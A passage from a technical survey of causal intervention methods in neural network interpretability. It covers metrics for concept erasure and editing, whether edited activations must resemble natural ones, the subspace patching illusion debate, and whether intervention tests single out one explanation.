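Suppose an edit is meant to remove the subject's number. The reading for the subject goes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.4), and the reading for "children" goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3). The first reading ends 0.1 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.80. The second moves by 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability is 0.79.

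If the same edit was meant to make the subject plural, its completeness is only 0.40 and its reliability 0.53. The edit meets Harding's conditions for either purpose, but by these scores it is a fairly good removal and a poor change. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its completeness as a removal would be 0.10, and its reliability would be only 0.18 because reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

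### The agreement experiment

Canby and colleagues took sentences from a collection of over a million Wikipedia sentences. They used 40% to train the validation probes, 40% to train the probes that guide the interventions, and 20% for testing. The validation probes identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the nearby noun's with 94.4%. About 83% of the sentences had no suitable nearby noun, so they could measure selectivity only on the remaining 17%, or roughly 50,000 test sentences.

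The interventions used data that kept the natural correlation between the grammatical number of the subject and that of a nearby noun, because researchers can't always remove it in practice. Among test-set subjects with a suitable nearby noun, that noun was plural for about 29% of plural subjects and 14% of singular ones.

The removal methods were INLP and RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). RLACE looks for a subspace of r dimensions whose removal makes the property as hard as possible to predict. It treats this as a game between a linear predictor θ and a projection P:

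min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(zₙ, θ·Phₙ), with P = I − WᵀW,

where hₙ is an activation, zₙ is its value of the property, and the r rows of W are the directions to remove. The predictor tries to lower the loss and the projection tries to raise it. INLP fixes each direction before it looks for the next, whereas RLACE adjusts the whole subspace as the predictor responds.

The value-changing methods were AlterRep and three gradient-based edits guided by a nonlinear probe, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the probe's loss. PGD takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit, and AutoAttack combines several such searches. Each method's strength was adjustable, and the table gives the most reliable setting in BERT's final layer.

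| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The two removal methods affected other properties the least, but they also removed the least of the target property. After INLP, the validation probe still assigned an average probability of 83% to one of the two numbers.

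AlterRep leads only in BERT's last three layers. In the nine earlier layers, the gradient-based edits were more reliable than every linear method. Canby and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may encode number nonlinearly, while the last layer has to make it linearly readable for the output. They don't regard this as established, because the linear methods became less reliable in the final layer of GPT-2.

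More complete edits also had larger effects on the verb. BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time before any intervention, and the value-changing methods could bring this close to zero. Canby and colleagues take the link as a sign that completeness measures something real. But part of the gap between value-changing and removal methods follows from their different aims, since a perfect change makes BERT choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect removal should reduce its accuracy to around 50%. The comparison is more convincing within a single method, where stronger settings usually had a larger effect. For the gradient-based edits, the largest effects came at settings stronger than the most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had already fallen.

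### Whether removal is less reliable

An earlier version of the paper covered only BERT and concluded that removal was far less reliable than changing a value. The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 covers five models and drops that conclusion. These are the final-layer reliabilities, with gaps where they didn't have the computing power to run a method:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
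|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (remove) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE (remove) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep (change) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (change) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD (change) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (change) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

INLP, which removes a property, and AlterRep, which changes its value, make the fairest comparison because AlterRep uses the directions that INLP finds. AlterRep was more reliable in BERT and GPT-2, while INLP was more reliable in all three Pythia models. The nonlinear methods beat the linear ones everywhere except in the last layers of BERT. Every nonlinear method in the study changes a value, so the results can't show whether a nonlinear eraser would do as well.

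Because a nonlinear validation probe might favour nonlinear edits, Canby and colleagues repeated the tests on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear probes. The methods ranked in much the same order, though in BERT the two removal methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity than with nonlinear probes.

The target for removal is also open to dispute. A probe with no evidence about the subject could reasonably base its prediction on how common singular and plural subjects are. In the test set, 69.8% of subjects are singular, and a probe that always gave singular that probability would score a completeness of 0.60, even if the activations carried no information.

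Canby and colleagues reply that this answer would be right for a probe trained on erased activations, as in work on protecting private attributes. They are asking what a frozen network extracts from an activation. Neither the network nor the validation probe was trained on erased activations, so there is no reason to expect either to output the base rate. An activation that favours neither value should therefore produce an even split.

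The reply explains why they don't retrain the probes, but it doesn't show that the probes will give an even split on an unfamiliar activation. A probe can make an unwarranted confident prediction on such an activation, and the network can respond to it differently from the probe. An even split doesn't guarantee that the information is gone either. Suppose that after an edit the probe outputs (0.52, 0.48) for every singular subject and (0.48, 0.52) for every plural one. Completeness is 0.96, but the small difference still identifies grammatical number every time, and later layers could amplify it.

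Removal also requires a narrower range of probe scores than changing a property does. A probe with two outcomes converts a score into a probability, and a score of 0 gives each outcome 50%. If an eraser leaves the score at 2, the probe assigns 88% to plural and completeness is only 0.24. An edit meant to make the subject plural only needs a high score, since a score of 4 gives a completeness of 0.98 and a score of 6 gives almost 1. Some of the low completeness of removal methods may come from this difference rather than from information they failed to remove.

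All these results concern one task and two properties with two values each. Canby and colleagues chose a simple task so that they could compare models that all solve it almost perfectly, and they say the framework needs testing on harder tasks. Selectivity here measures only whether an edit preserves the nearby noun's number, so an edit that scrambles tense or sentence structure could still score 1.

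### The measures on newer models

In May 2026, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is larger than any model in the earlier study, and on the small Pythia-70M. It tested no removal methods, so it can't show whether removing a property works better than changing it, but it shows how stable the ranking of value-changing methods is.

Its own method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), needs no probe to guide the edit. To turn "is" into "are", it moves the activation in the direction that raises the model's score for "are" relative to its score for "is". In the final layer, each step is

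h ← h + α(w_are − w_is),

where w_are and w_is are the output weights for the two words and α is the step size. On the Wikipedia agreement sentences, the final-layer scores were:

| Method | Llama: completeness, selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness, selectivity | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94, 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00, 0.32 | 0.49 |
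| FGSM | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54, 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71, 0.53 | 0.61 |

The paper also reports a reliability of 0.47 for PGD on Pythia-70M, but that row is identical to the one for Llama, which looks like a copying error.

FGSM scored at least 0.92 on every Pythia model in the earlier study but did much worse in the 2026 study, where it fell behind AlterRep on Llama. Tuning may explain some of the drop. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of ε between 0.005 and 5 and found that 0.112 worked best for BERT, while the 2026 study lists only 0.5, 1 and 10. On some tasks with Pythia-70M, the probes that guide FGSM and PGD were only about 70% accurate. A low score may therefore reflect a weak probe or a badly chosen ε more than the method itself.

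The paper also tested the methods on grammatical tasks from the CausalGym benchmark, where the property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition. On several tasks, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1. The preposition type probably hardly varied in those sentences, in which case the validation probe's output would be the same regardless of the edit.

HDMI's high scores don't make it a good test of whether a model uses the subject's number. HDMI chooses each edit for its effect on the verb, so the verb would change even if the model didn't represent number. The validation probes test the link in the opposite direction, from verb to number. Pushing the final layer towards "are" also makes a probe classify the subject as plural.

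## Whether changed activations must resemble natural ones

An edit can produce an activation that no sentence would produce. If the verb in the network's output then changes, this may show how the network handles sentences, or only how it responds to an artificial activation.

On a strict view, a network's response to an activation counts as evidence only if a real input could produce that activation. Training shapes the network's behaviour on the states its inputs produce, but its behaviour on other states is arbitrary. A claim about grammatical agreement in BERT concerns how it processes sentences, so its response to a state that no sentence can produce has no bearing on the claim. This view would rule out most tests that erase a property, because few natural inputs lack the property being erased.

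On a permissive view, any activation is informative, because the weights determine the network's response to every possible activation, and this response is part of the mechanism. Some questions can only be answered with unnatural activations. Suppose two neurons have the same value on every input, and the output copies one of them. Natural activations can't show which neuron it copies, but setting one neuron to 1 and the other to 0 can.

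The strict view would exclude most of the interventions described so far. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if they fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also found that three common methods produce activations that measurably diverge from natural ones: adding the difference between two groups' averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS).

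Copying a component's entire activation from another input doesn't avoid the problem, because the rest of the run still comes from the original input. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) replaced the full activations at two words of a movie review with those from a review with the opposite sentiment. In one layer of Pythia-410M, this moved the output 22% further than replacing the whole review did. Copying an entire layer at every position avoids mixing the two runs, but it only reproduces the other input's output.

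### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an unnatural activation can produce exactly the result a researcher predicted. Their illusion combines two directions in a component's activation space:

- A disconnected direction carries the property, but no change along it affects the output.
- A dormant direction can affect the output, but its value hardly differs between inputs.

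For example, suppose a component's activation has two values. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always 0. The component adds its second value to a score, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones. The network outputs "wave" if the score is positive and "waves" otherwise. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the activation from "the men" into a run on "the man".

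| Part copied | Activation | Score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | waves |
| First value | (1, 0) | −0.5 | waves |
| Second value | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | waves |
| Both values | (1, 0) | −0.5 | waves |
| Part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | wave |

In the last row, the two activations have coordinates of −0.71 and 0.71 along the diagonal. The patch adds their difference, 1.41, times the direction (1, 1)/√2, which equals (1, 1). The difference comes entirely from the disconnected first value, but the patch also moves the dormant second value to 1, which no input does. The verb changes as if the researcher had found the network's representation of number, although the component contributes nothing to agreement.

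One could also describe the same component as containing two number signals that normally cancel out, because copying the part along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1) and lowers the score by 1, while copying the part along (1, 1)/√2 raises it by 1. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task, using the order of the two names as the property. Copying the wrong order should make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in a block of neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after the block. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

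The table gives the average reduction in the margin between the right and wrong names, followed by the share of answers that flipped. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average.

| Part copied | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |

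The neurons behave like the component in the example. Copying all of them did not help, while copying one direction had a sizeable effect, most of which vanished without the disconnected part. The residual stream direction kept its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so they removed the part that the name mover heads do not use to choose where to attend.)

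The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Such directions therefore don't depend on anything the block has learned. The researchers expect to find such directions in most blocks of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

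They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing activations along a single direction could switch the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated the effect. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

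In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as discoveries about distributed representations. Natural activations can vary along disconnected directions, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too.

They support this with a small network from the original paper. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit therefore carries x to the output. But the part of that unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that removing the disconnected part makes even the right direction look illusory.

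Patching the subspace spanned by (0, 0.4, 0.2) requires rescaling the vector to length 1, and the figure of 1.8 comes from skipping this step. Rescaling multiplies the change by five and gives exactly 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the vector, but mistakenly expect this to make the discrepancy worse. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The output depends on only one direction, so every patch has the same connected part, and this network can't be used to test whether the check works. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the neurons' activation space can affect the output.

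Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The direction in the neurons flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. It did reduce the margin in favor of the right name by 46.7%, but they point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also halve the margin. GPT-2's average margin was much larger than that, however, with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and the reduction lowers them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together could flip the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only insert the other answer.

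The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons. The groups disagree about whether a direction that works only when separated from the rest of its component reveals structure the network uses. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one block after another, and the result with random weights supports them. But they concede that their argument depends on blocks of neurons and attention heads being meaningful units. In the three-unit network, a rotation of the hidden units swaps the roles of the faithful and illusory directions.

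### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

These effects, summed over a full set of orthogonal directions, equal w·Δ, the effect of copying everything. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the agreement example, the two diagonal parts have effects of 1 and −1, so the whole has an effect of 0.

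DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with copying another region of the sentence. The median effect of DAS at these places was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Training the directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, instead of to produce the source's answer, removed most of DAS's excess effect.

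They recommend reporting the effect of changing the whole activation alongside the effect of changing it along each learned direction. This comparison reveals inflated effects, but it can't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), while the illusory direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

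### When divergence is harmless and when it misleads

Grant and colleagues argue that whether unnatural activations are harmful depends on the claim being made. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to the activation leaves the result the same, even if it makes the activation unnatural. This is harmless if the claim is about what the layer computes, but it can mislead someone studying the individual terms of the multiplication.

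Divergence from natural activations can also be harmless along directions that affect the output. Suppose the natural activations are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and later layers use only the sign of the second value. Replacing the second value of (3, 3) with that of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally but produces the same output as (3, 3).

A harmful case involves what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention. They illustrate it with an activation (a, b, c, d) that feeds three units:

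u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5), u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5), u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d).

The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. To change the answer from "B" to "A", the researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
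| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both edits give the predicted answer, but the first relies on u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. An edit's side effects may also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a context signal that can make the network answer "C". After the first edit, a signal above 0.75 produces that answer, while an unedited run needs a signal above 1.25. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would miss the difference.

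One safeguard they suggest is to move each edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. For both edits this point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network answers "B", so neither edit appears to succeed any longer. But this point is the average of the two natural A activations, so a point between natural activations can itself be unnatural. As a result, the safeguard also rejects the second edit, which had worked through a unit that natural A activations use.

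### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues tested is an additional training loss for DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss:

L = ½‖h̃ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h̃, h*).

Here h̃ is the edited activation, and h* is the average activation over natural inputs that already have the values the edit should produce. If an edit should make the subject plural and keep "children" plural, h* is the average over sentences with two plural nouns.

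In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Another version of the loss considers only the directions that DAS has aligned with variables. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with this version alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another). IIA was 99.9% with this version and 99.7% with the usual loss. When alignments were trained on some classes and tested on others, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA.

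These results suggest that less divergent alignments generalise better, at least in a simple setting. But the loss penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. They also warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The target h* is an average, so it can have the same problem as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0).

Some researchers instead measure afterwards how far their edits moved the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this measurement for edits that changed the confidence Gemma 3 expressed in its answers. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Edits at the next position moved activations about as far but did not have the same effect on confidence, which is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the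 effect.

A cosine similarity above 0.99 is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway. The natural range started at 0.997, so a similarity just above 0.99 would lie outside it. Such measures also barely change when an edit moves an activation slightly along a dormant direction. If an activation has length 100 and an edit adds 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity is still 0.99995. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to test detectors by adding to real models pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts. The experimenter then knows which interventions succeed through an added pathway.

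### Size-matched nulls

An ablation can do damage by removing information or simply by making a large change to an activation at a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate these effects by comparing each ablation with a control change of the same size. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence.

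Mean ablation adds Δ = μ − h(x) to a block's activation, where μ is the average activation. The size-matched null adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the change has the same length and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia used ten shuffles for each block and tested on 50,000 images. They define the content effect C as accuracy under the null minus accuracy under the real ablation, so C is positive if the real ablation lowers accuracy more.

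In the smallest version, MambaVision-T, removing one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, well within the ±0.10 margin set before the main runs. Removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29. The block's high rank therefore reflects its sensitive location more than the information it carries.

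Two classifiers without Mamba blocks showed that the test can detect content effects. The content share in the last column is the typical size of C relative to the typical damage, corrected for noise. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage from every block.

| Model (12 blocks each) | Average damage per block | Blocks where the ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the null was significantly worse | Content share |
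|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 6 | 2 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |

Relative to the damage, content matters about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, but removing any one block does less harm in MambaVision-T. Content matters much more for whole groups of blocks. Removing all six attention blocks caused a 20.6-point drop, compared with 7.8 points for nulls that shuffled the blocks of each stage in the same way. Testing one block at a time hides this effect, just as it hides a component's role when other components compensate for its ablation.

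The null can be unnatural too, since shuffling may put large values where the network normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the test on MambaVision-T with a null that flips signs at random but keeps each value's magnitude, and found about the same average content effect. This null is a weaker control because about half of its values match those in the real ablation.

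Resampling, which replaces an activation with a natural value, ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did. It did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and less in none. Resampling typically changes the activation about 1.4 times as much, so a natural replacement value doesn't guarantee that the damage reflects lost information.

### How each account treats an unnatural activation

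The accounts of a proper intervention give different verdicts on the activation (0, 1) in the agreement example.

Harding's conditions don't require natural activations. A probe for the subject's number would use the first value, which the patch moves from −1 to 0. This makes the probe's output less certain and raises the probability of "plural", so the patch meets both the ablate and modify conditions. The second value never varies in the training data, so using it wouldn't help probes for other properties, and the control condition appears to hold. The verb changes as expected, and a researcher would conclude that the network uses this component to represent number. A size-matched control would cast doubt on this conclusion, because about 38% of random edits of the same length also produce "wave".

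Li and Janson also allow unnatural values, since their best constant need not be a value the component takes on any input. In the example, setting the component to (0, 0) changes nothing, so the component's ablation loss gap is zero and it counts as unimportant, while any damage from setting it to (0, 1) would count as spoofing.

With causal abstraction, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. If the researcher aligns the diagonal direction with the subject's number, the alignment map is defined because both of the direction's values, −0.71 and 0.71, occur on natural inputs. This holds even though the combined activation (0, 1) is unnatural. Every swap between singular and plural subjects then gives the predicted verb, and the IIA is 100%. If the researcher aligns the whole component instead, these swaps always fail.

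Causal scrubbing takes each component's activation from a real input, so (0, 1) would not arise, and the hypothesis that the component doesn't matter would pass. This result depends on how the researcher divides the network. If the two diagonal directions are separate nodes, resampling can combine 0.71 along one with −0.71 along the other, which gives (0, 1). The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues don't rule out (0, 1), because their concretisation function can output any activation.

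Joshi and colleagues would first ask what the researcher wants to claim. The patch to (0, 1) is direct evidence that editing this component can control the verb. But if the claim is that the component passes the subject's number to the output on ordinary sentences, the quantity to estimate is the effect of swapping its whole activation, which is zero.

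## Whether passing an intervention test singles out one explanation

Two researchers can propose different algorithms for the same network and both get an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. This happens more easily when they have more freedom to choose the alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, and some further assumptions hold, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the same task.

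### The alignment theorem

The theorem replaces the rotation that DAS learns with any function φ that is one-to-one and reversible, and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one by one. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation from which the network produces it without a tie.
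- The network has enough neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own, in the order of computation, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

A small network for subject-verb agreement illustrates the proof. It outputs "wave" if the first value of its activation is above 0.5 and "waves" otherwise, so its output depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural.

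| Sentence | Subject | Nearby noun | Activation | Verb | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | singular | singular | (0, 0) | waves | (1, 1) |
| 2 | singular | plural | (0, 1) | waves | (2, 2) |
| 3 | plural | singular | (1, 0) | wave | (3, 3) |
| 4 | plural | plural | (1, 1) | wave | (4, 4) |

Consider a roundabout algorithm for the same task. It checks whether the two nouns match in number. If they do, the verb takes the nearby noun's number, and if they don't, it takes the opposite number. The algorithm is always right, but the network never compares the nouns. The proof aligns the two anyway:

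1. Give every activation in the table new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the sentence by itself.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for the variable "the nouns match", which is true for sentences 1 and 4. The second coordinate is the spare.
3. Copy the first coordinate from sentence 2 into sentence 1, which gives (2, 1). No sentence has these coordinates, so φ⁻¹ can still take any unused value there. The algorithm's answer is "wave", because the nearby noun in sentence 1 is singular and the copied variable says that the nouns don't match.
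4. Pick an activation that no sentence produces and that makes the network output "wave", such as (0.9, 0.3), and let φ⁻¹(2, 1) equal it. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, with a different activation each time.

After every swap, the network now gives the algorithm's answer, so the IIA is 100%. But φ⁻¹ is in effect a lookup table of those answers, and the network only turns the chosen activation into a verb.

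The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the information needed to compute later variables. Unused activations are always available because the swaps use only countably many, while each output has uncountably many. This argument assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, whereas computers have finite precision. Under the same assumption, the paper also proves that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

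Requiring edited activations to be natural would block the construction, because φ leaves no natural activations for it to use. But Grant and colleagues proved that this requirement would also exclude many ordinary swaps.

### Experiments with nonlinear maps

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data. To test this, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained nonlinear maps by gradient descent, as in DAS, and evaluated them on new pairs of inputs. The maps were reversible residual networks, which are neural networks that can also be run exactly backwards.

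On hierarchical equality, IIA with linear maps was again much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network holds the two equality relations. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each of A, B and C is true when a given pair of vectors is equal. The formula "B and (A or C)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate variables. A special training method made each network store the intermediate variables of one formula in chosen neurons of its second layer. The table shows the approximate IIA of both formulas at those neurons.

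| Formula imposed by training | Map | IIA for that formula | IIA for the other formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | nonlinear | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| B and (A or C) | linear | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| B and (A or C) | nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right formula in both cases, and nonlinear maps could not tell the two apart.

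For language models, the paper tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task. The algorithm had a single variable, which records which of the two names the sentence repeats. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, although the two smallest never learned the task. When the weights were random, the alignment was perfect at every size. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied that ability.

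Training did not always find an alignment. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map reached 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% with 1,280,000. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it was probably too complex for the reversible network to learn. In one of five further training runs of the largest Pythia model, the model learned the task but the search found no good alignment.

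### Searching small networks exhaustively

Rival explanations can pass even without elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test them all. They followed two strategies:

- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes.
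- **Algorithm first.** Write down an algorithm, then look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exactly one of A and B is true" (XOR). They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer for every input. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only B is true, 0.6 when only A is true, and 1 when both are true. If activations above 0.2 count as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.5 it copies A, and with 0.8 it computes "A and B". The choice for one neuron constrains the choices for later ones, but the 85 circuits still had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

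The algorithm-first search covered two formulas for XOR and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula. These alignments use groups of neurons without rotation or any other change of coordinates, so restricting φ to linear functions would not rule out any of them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

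Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list every circuit in it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

Some of these explanations can be true together. The counts treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain more than one copy of an algorithm, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest. A circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed may contribute little when the network is intact. Two different formulas with perfect alignments are harder to reconcile, unless the network computes both.

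### Allowing only linear maps

In the agreement example, a linear map can't align the network with the roundabout algorithm. Under that algorithm, copying "the nouns match" from sentence 2 into sentence 1 changes the verb to "wave", and so does copying it from sentence 1 into sentence 2. For the network to match this, both swaps would have to raise the first value from 0 to above 0.5. With a linear map, one swap adds a vector to the activation and the reverse swap subtracts the same vector, so they can't both raise the first value.

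*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds the restriction into its definition. A network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible translations, which the researcher must specify. The paper shows why this choice matters using a circuit for hierarchical equality. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. If D₂ is replaced with a variable that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree, the new variable records whether the second pair is equal. In this description, the circuit checks each pair and compares the results.

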